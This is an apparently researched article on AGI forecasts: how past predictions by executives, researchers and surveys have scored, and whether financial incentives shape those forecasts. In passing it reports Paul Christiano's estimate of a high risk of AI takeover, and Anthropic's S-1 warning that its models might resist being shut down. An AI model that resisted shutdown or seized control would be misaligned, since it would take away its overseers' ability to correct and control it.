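In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again. The new terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if the panel confirmed AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, but an amendment in April 2026 removed that condition.

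Marcus and Brundage also left the decision to judges, and the Forecasting Research Institute left it to a vote of its own panel. None of them relied on a written definition alone. A forecast of AGI on these terms is partly a forecast of what the judges will think, and their idea of what counts as general can change as they get used to better machines.

In its charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned", safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Legg's 65% for 2028 nearly meets that condition. OpenAI could answer that minimal AGI isn't the AGI in its charter, that Google DeepMind isn't ahead, or, if it adopted Brockman's opinion, that OpenAI has already built AGI. The definition is so loose that nobody outside the company can say when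 the promise takes effect.

### If there is no single moment

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, doubts that there will be a turning point. According to 吴, Karpathy thinks AGI will blend into growth already under way, and people may be unable to find the bend in the growth curve even in hindsight.

Single abilities can still improve suddenly. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped in September, though ARC Prize puts it at 62.7% with the standard harness rather than the 66% first reported. By 17 November, ARC Prize was listing GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. AI writing was still poor that month. When abilities improve this unevenly, the average over many of them can still rise quite smoothly, and the date of "AGI" depends on the level a forecaster chooses as the threshold.

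The dates experts give depend on which milestone they are asked about. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but put AGI, if it comes this century, at 2050. An article that reported only one of those dates would make the same people look like enthusiasts or sceptics. Forecasters also define AGI differently, so when FutureSearch, a forecasting company, charted how well-known forecasters had changed their minds, it had to apply one definition to all of them. That definition was roughly that AI can do most cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, and FutureSearch admitted that it was "a bit of a stretch" for some.

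A forecaster's date can also change because their definition of AGI has changed. Hassabis's estimate went from 5–10 years in January to 2–3 years in October. If he no longer requires AGI to have an athlete's physical skill, some of that change comes from the easier definition rather than from his view of AI. Google DeepMind has published a scheme that would make such shifts easier to see, with five levels of performance and a separate measure of how many kinds of task a system can do. A forecaster could use it to give one probability that by 2029 AI will match a typical adult at most cognitive tasks, and a much lower probability that it will match the best people at all of them.

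## How past forecasts have turned out

Many of the dates AI forecasters have predicted have already passed. The results help show which forecasters tend to predict too early or too late, and by how much, though they can't settle whether AGI will arrive by 2029.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters often score themselves with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability someone stated and what happened:

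score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. When an event fails to happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.81 and one who gave it 20% scores 0.04. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than that over many questions would have scored better by always answering 50%.

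Forecasters who exaggerate can expect worse scores under this rule, where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely. Her expected score is 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.27 if she says 95% to sound more impressive.

Shane Legg's 65% forecast for minimal AGI by 2028 will give him a Brier score of 0.12 if it arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't (lower is better). Nobody can score Demis Hassabis's "two to three years" this way, because he gave no probability. If AGI hasn't arrived by late 2029, critics will call him wrong, and he can reply that he only meant it was likely. Company leaders have stated so few probabilities that we can mostly judge their records only by whether what they predicted happened on time.

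### Early dates from company leaders

In April 2024 Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, wrongly guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. Gary Marcus offered to bet him $1 million, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet again, and says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that Musk answered neither offer.

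Marcus treats the second prediction as the first with a later date. The second differs slightly, because it leaves out physical work but requires AI to be superhuman at everything else. Still, the predicted date has moved back almost as fast as time has passed. Musk's milestone was about 20 months away in April 2024, and 28 months later it was still 16 months away. Musk is too optimistic so regularly that other people can profit by betting against him. Tangermann's *Elon Musk Haters Have Found a Hilariously Easy Way to Make Money* describes a trader who made over $36,000 on the prediction market Polymarket by betting against Musk's promises, including one about Tesla's self-driving software.

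Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, which is fair for most office work, but he was much closer to right about programming. OpenAI released an agent in July 2025 that could book a trip, but assistants of this kind struggled to attract users, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). By September, however, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in money at a rate of over $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

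Dario Amodei's best-known miss is also about code. In March 2025 he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. In October he told Salesforce's CEO, Marc Benioff, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to "many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, put the real share at about half of the code that Anthropic's staff were adding to their shared codebase. Greenblatt was reading the prediction generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone. It was much further off for professional programming as a whole.

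Greenblatt expected it to take 9 to 15 months to reach 90%, so by his estimate Amodei's timeline was too short by a factor of two and a half to three. He minded the error less than Amodei's failure to admit it plainly. He also doubted that the 90% figure meant much, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of little value. He guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would still work less than twice as fast. But he praised Amodei for making a checkable prediction, and worried that criticism like his own would discourage executives from making them.

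The AI Forecast Ledger lists one success among the five predictions it had settled by September 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The low success rate may not be typical of AI forecasts, because the site picks "the loudest public predictions", and people are most likely to be loud about extreme ones.

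Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. Cheaper readings had led hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his idea of the profession on a former student who "never talked to people" and spent all his time reading images. About a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans now have federal approval, so Hinton's forecast of AI's abilities was more accurate than his forecast of its effect on radiologists' jobs.

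### Anthropic's date of early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office in an official document that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". Jack Clark, one of its founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. About two months later, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he knew of no other AI company with an official forecast.

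Greenblatt tried to turn Amodei's forecast into something people could check. He reasoned that a system like the one Amodei had described should be able to advance AI research without human help, take over nearly all the remote scientific work at a typical laboratory, and do the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Greenblatt put the chance that the forecast would come true at about 6%. Anthropic gave no number, so he assumed it meant around 50%. With those probabilities, a failed forecast would give Greenblatt a Brier score of 0.004 and Anthropic 0.25 (lower is better), while a correct one would give Greenblatt 0.88.

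To make the forecast checkable before 2027, Greenblatt worked backwards from the assumption that powerful AI would finish training in March 2027, with fairly smooth progress until then. By June 2026, AI would have to complete most engineering tasks that take a company's staff two weeks. By September it would have to complete most tasks that take many months, and by December it would have to do research engineering with little or no human help. METR's trend at the time pointed to much less progress. By the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks that take people 16 hours with 50% success, and tasks that take them three hours with 80% success.

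An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached both figures in April, about eight months earlier than Greenblatt had extrapolated from that trend. But the schedule he had derived for Anthropic required a horizon of many months by September. He had suggested halving METR's 50% horizon to estimate how AI does on real engineering work inside a company, which gives about nine hours for Mythos Preview. In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing most research tasks of four to eight hours. Both results are far short of what the schedule required.

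Anthropic never endorsed this schedule, and a sudden breakthrough could still make its forecast come true. Greenblatt also warned that if a company kept its strongest models private, outsiders might not be able to tell promptly whether the forecast had come true. Parts of Amodei's description of powerful AI have already been met. It includes proving unsolved theorems, which AI did repeatedly in 2026, but also writing extremely good novels. His own forecast from June 2026 already allows until mid-2028.

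### Forecasts that were too slow

People outside the AI companies have more often underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with various groups' predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd, whose 2025 case for AGI by 2030 many readers had dismissed as hype.

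In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than most people's.

Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked reasonable in October. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out to be too optimistic.

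He gives two reasons for his misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. A score that doubles at regular intervals takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, but a person looking at a chart naturally expects it to go from 10% to only 12% in that time.

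Todd found that company leaders were the main group to predict progress too early, though "only a little". His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. Amodei's prediction about code fits this rule, if Greenblatt's estimate was right. The rule leaves more uncertainty about longer forecasts. If Hassabis's two to three years could take up to three times as long, AGI could arrive at any time between late 2028 and late 2035. Nobody has tested the rule over periods that long, because the leaders' longer forecasts haven't come due yet.

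The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024 the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at top AI venues, and it presented the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. According to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026, about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

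Todd had given a Millennium-type result a 7% chance by December 2027, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%. The optimists score 0.04 and the pessimists 0.49. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the wave of mathematical results in 2025, though Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

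The AI Impacts survey is a limited sample of expert opinion. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, notes that AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses and got replies from about 10%. Researchers at the leading companies, who had the best view of what was coming, were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names.

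Survey respondents also estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't keep revising in the same direction, because they could have noticed the pattern and adjusted for it. The three revisions toward earlier dates suggest that 2042 may also be too late, but the evidence is weak because there are only three and they came from partly different groups.

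The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, and 38 of its near-term questions have since resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, also underestimated AI progress. Language models scored well above expectations on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. This is stronger evidence than Todd's because the organisers set the questions years before anyone knew the answers. When the institute repeated some questions to its current panel of experts and superforecasters after nine months, it found that by spring 2026 the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact.

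### A group that got 2025 about right

"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is an overstatement. In a survey AI Digest ran at the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
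| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

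Most of these forecasters read AI Digest's newsletter or followed it on X, so they probably paid much closer attention to AI than the public did. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. They were nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks and too optimistic about one, but they still underestimated revenue by almost half.

Respondents did worse on the survey questions that asked for a probability. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models could be, and the survey asked whether it would raise those ratings during the year. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for the ability to act independently. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the contrast with the benchmark forecasts suggests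 that it is easier to extrapolate benchmark scores than to judge whether a model has become dangerous.

### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

The scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is unusually easy to check because it makes many numerical predictions with dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by estimating, for each one, how fast AI had progressed compared with the scenario. They found that AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace overall, and in July 2026 they revised this to about 75% as more data came in.

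The scenario was furthest off on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose to only 74.5%, which was less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, and the gap between actual and predicted revenue has since widened. Todd notes that the scenario predicted revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

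The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped theirs by subject before combining them, which gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse guide, even though it would have made their forecasts look more accurate. The score for coding time horizons was even less certain, because the original graph contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as their model implied.

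In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Stretching the timeline by the July figure instead gives summer 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the 65% figure and got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The forecasters were describing the scenario they considered most likely, and their median dates were later. Events should usually move more slowly than in the scenario, so progress at 75% of its pace is roughly what one would hope to see if they were sincere about their uncertainty. Naam is less impressed because agents are much further behind the scenario in the company data he uses, but he doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they wrote.

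### From test scores to AGI

Half of the people in the AI Digest survey expected human-level AI by 2030, and as a group they were about right on benchmarks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to infer from this that they will be right about 2030 too.

Epoch AI tested whether people's accuracy in predicting benchmark scores is good evidence for a near date. If it were, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 should have predicted the 2025 scores better than those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well, and the slight lead of those with later dates could be due to chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either group's view of AGI.

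That result is less surprising given that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades away, and he and Lifland disagree mainly about how well benchmarks measure progress towards it. Lifland expected high scores in 2026, but such scores don't show that Erdil is wrong.

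Benchmarks may also be the part of AI progress that people are most likely to underestimate. Companies work hard to raise their scores on well-known tests, and AI has improved fastest on the kind of checkable task that tests contain. An analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had also underestimated benchmark scores. They had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Similarly, Hanania writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that, as of 2026, people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been right, but that AI has not yet transformed the world as some predicted. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on jobs or economic growth so far, as he and most other forecasters expected.

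Many of the people who grade past forecasts have a stake in the result. Todd had published a case for AGI by 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and although they were open about their misses, they also decided which predictions to grade and how. Marcus has argued for years that the field overpromises, and he chose as his example Musk, whose forecasts have been the most consistently early in the field. These choices explain much of the apparent conflict between "AI is overhyped" and "everyone underestimated it". Some of the most prominent executives named dates that were too early, while most estimates from surveys and tournaments were too low.

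*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts can't have a track record of predicting AGI itself, because it hasn't happened yet. Their answers also depend heavily on the question. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median answer was 2042 for when AI could do every task, but 2098 for when it could automate every occupation. One might expect the two dates to be close, and AI Impacts is not sure why they are 56 years apart. Because the date can move that far with the wording, the respondents as a group don't have a firm forecast of either event.

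Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, shows that a forecaster can be right about the trends and still get the date wrong. Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast that power was becoming available. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the present boom and with assumptions that held up better than her critics' did. But her method put AGI in the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040. Someone forecasting 2029 today could instead be too early, by predicting computing power and test scores correctly but underestimating how much more AGI requires.

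## Whether money explains who forecasts what

If forecasts of AGI by 2029 were only a sales pitch, people with nothing to sell would mostly expect it later. AI companies would also sound less sure in private, or in documents where a false statement could get them sued, than they do on stage.

### Forecasters without a product

The panel that gave 2050 as its median date for AGI has much less to sell than the companies do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains that the panel is part of a three-year survey. Each month the institute questions the same group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Some of the industry members have a stake in AI, but the superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting other things accurately.

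Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AGI was before 2100 and, if it came, when. The median probability was 80% in both groups. Assuming AGI came by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. After accounting for the 20% chance of no AGI this century, the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and even odds by the late 2050s.

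The panel's forecast is decades later than the company leaders' dates, as the sales explanation predicts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found a gap in the panel's earlier forecasts, the vast majority of which fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

Some of the gap comes from the wording. The institute's threshold for AGI is much higher than Legg's for minimal AGI, and its panelists predicted when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute had to revise an earlier report because of confusion over this kind of question.

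The panel also answered before GPT-6 Astra came out and before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. The panelists would probably give earlier dates for AGI now, but they tend to change their forecasts slowly. Over nine months, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040 rose by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.4.

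### People who gave something up

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, when the company was asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who at the time gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2027, refused, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the policy that May, OpenAI dropped it and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. His nonprofit now depends on people taking seriously forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, but that interest is much smaller than the equity he was willing to lose.

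Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, but now guessed 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043. He had given up a job at a leading AI company and shared its alarm about the technology, but 2029 was near the early end of his range.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, weeks before it filed to sell shares to the public. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he left the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Mrinank Sharma, who had left Anthropic in February, wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. Their resignations are good evidence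 that they were worried, but neither resignation depended on AGI arriving by a particular year.

Paul Christiano has closer ties to the industry. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent the method of training models on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, on 9 September 2026. He also sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

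Christiano said in a lecture in Toronto on 9 November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. He spoke only for himself and said that any number for the risk would be a subjective opinion.

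In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, Infobae notes. If "high" still meant something like 15% in November, he thought a takeover by late 2029 was unlikely, but that the risk was far too high to accept. AI that could take over would presumably exceed most definitions of AGI, so his odds of AGI by then must be higher than his odds of a takeover. His timeline was longer in 2023, when Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* gave it as a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He now thinks that in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

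Christiano wants AI development to slow down, a view OpenAI would have little reason to pay someone to express. But he also runs a safety research organisation, and Infobae relays Gizmodo's remark that urgency helps such groups raise money. Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to treat fundraising as the whole explanation.

Kokotajlo, Coxon and Christiano all used to work at OpenAI. People who leave an AI company lose some of their financial interest in it, but they may keep the optimism about its methods that led them to join, and they still know many of the same people. Their forecasts are therefore evidence of sincerity, but are not independent of their former employers' forecasts. Forecasts of near dates seem to correlate more with closeness to the leading companies than with a current financial stake in them. That closeness could give people better information or a shared blind spot.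 Outsiders have tended to underestimate progress, which is a reason to think that better information explains at least part of the pattern.

### What employees expect

In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff, and the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults similar questions, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The table also includes figures from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* and, for economic growth, from IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*.

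| Expectation | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About 25% agree | About 25% agree |
| It will be able to by 2027 | About 90% agree | 38% agree |
| It will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% agree | 39% agree |
| Share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 75% on average | 28% on average (workers only) |
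| US economic growth in 2030, inferred from their answers | 17.1% (median) | 5.4% (median) |

Anthropic's staff and the public rate today's AI similarly, but the staff expect more from it in the future. TecnoAndroid argues that if the staff were more optimistic only because they had seen better models, they should also rate today's AI more highly than the public does. The staff could answer that they have seen how fast the models improve, which a person can't learn from using one model. Experience with AI explains only part of the difference. Of the Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it and 96% at Anthropic. The staff's financial interest, the kind of people Anthropic hires and what they see at work could each account for some of the rest, but the survey can't separate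 their effects.

Anthropic published the results in October, shortly before it filed to sell shares. Investors would have liked the 91% figure, but they may have been less pleased that most of the staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, because unemployment that high would invite heavy regulation.

Anonymous remarks are a better guide to what employees say in private. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios report from 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources. According to Axios, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies' most powerful internal models were safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold releases back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements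 that could slow its releases.

If the public warnings were mainly for show, one would expect employees to be calmer in private, but these employees were not. They could have been trying to impress a reporter, but they got no personal publicity from it, and a company can't sell a model it is afraid to release. The alarm didn't visibly help the share price either. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares fell below their offer price for the first time in premarket trading that day, though other news may have been responsible.

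### What US law lets a company claim

Most talk about AGI is vague praise or prediction, which US securities law punishes less than false statements of fact.

Courts call vague praise "puffery" and assume that no reasonable investor relies on it. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by Dogecoin investors against Elon Musk, who had promoted the cryptocurrency as the future currency of Earth. The judge ruled that Musk's statements were aspirational and that nobody could show them to be false. A court would probably treat "Welcome to the AGI era" as puffery too.

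Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't sue a public company over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholders' suit over Tesla's self-driving technology, partly because some of the disputed statements concerned future plans.

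Congress excluded initial public offerings and companies whose shares don't yet trade publicly from that protection. People who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over an important false statement in its registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if leaving out facts made the opinion misleading. An executive who wrote "we believe AGI will arrive by 2028" in such a document would face the most legal risk if he privately doubted it or hid good reasons for doubt.

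False claims about what a product already does get the least legal protection. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. They settled without admitting or denying the findings. A company could face similar trouble for inventing a benchmark score to attract investors, but probably not for declaring AGI without defining it.

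### What Anthropic told investors

These rules applied to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. According to CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might resist being shut down.

A company risks little by including long warnings in an IPO filing, because investors can sue over an important risk it left out but have little reason to sue over one it included. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. But Anthropic warned that its technology could cause human extinction, which few companies, if any, have ever told investors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).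 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used only 38 pages for its own risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Readers of Amodei's essays might have expected Anthropic's S-1 filing to contain stronger warnings about existential risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic mentioned the risk only briefly and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. But he found the filing as ambitious as the company's public statements about what AI will be able to do. Anthropic's main business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed.

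The economic figures in the filing are more modest. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic cited an outside estimate that AI would have a total economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and called it probably too low. World output was $118 trillion last year. Spread over six years, the estimate comes to about 3% of that output, far below the 17% annual growth that Anthropic's staff seem to expect. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) quotes a passage that would make sense even if AGI never came. It values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025 and describes the "near-term opportunity" as making them more productive.

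The filing is more restrained than Amodei's essays, as one would expect if the essays were marketing. But every company has good legal reason to be modest about benefits in a prospectus, so a company that sincerely believed his forecasts might have written much the same thing.

### Money already promised

A company's spending is harder to dismiss as marketing than its statements are. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases by 10 November, nearly all of them for computing. Cabot Wealth, using a slightly earlier total of $895 billion, says nearly $450 billion of it falls before the end of 2030 and calls the spending an all-or-nothing bet on AI.

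The bet looks less extreme next to Anthropic's sales. Payments of $450 billion by the end of 2030 come to roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. It would have to grow by more than half to cover these payments, and by more to cover salaries and other expenses. But quarterly revenue had just grown about twelvefold in a year. Anthropic needs AI to keep selling well, which could happen without AGI.

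Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of late October, including leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The total shows that these companies expect demand for AI to grow enormously. It is weaker evidence that they expect AGI by a particular date, because they could use much of the capacity for ordinary cloud computing if AGI were late.

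Large spending commitments change the incentives of the executives who make them. An executive who signs a contract for $50 billion of computing power shows conviction, but a year later needs investors to stay optimistic because the company is still paying for it. A forecast made before signing is therefore better evidence than the same forecast repeated afterwards.

OpenAI's projections for investors are similarly ambiguous. In February 2026, CNBC reported that the company expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. That is an enormous sum for one company but only 0.7% of Anthropic's $40 trillion figure for knowledge work. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's finance department doubts the date, because competition could keep the price of AGI far below its value. But an investor could also believe the projection without expecting AGI at all.

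Amodei's call to slow down is not yet strong evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic has so far given up little for it. Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model, Reuters reported. Anthropic also told investors in a filing that frequent, overlapping releases were "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

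Investors have a different incentive from executives, because they can lose money by being too optimistic or too pessimistic. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that around the time of the filing, some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. The top of the price range in November implied $1.02 trillion. That is a large valuation for a company with a net loss, but it is about 2.5% of what Anthropic says knowledge workers produce in one year. Investors who were confident that Anthropic would soon have a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and keep a good share of the profits should have been willing to pay much more.

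### What interest rates imply

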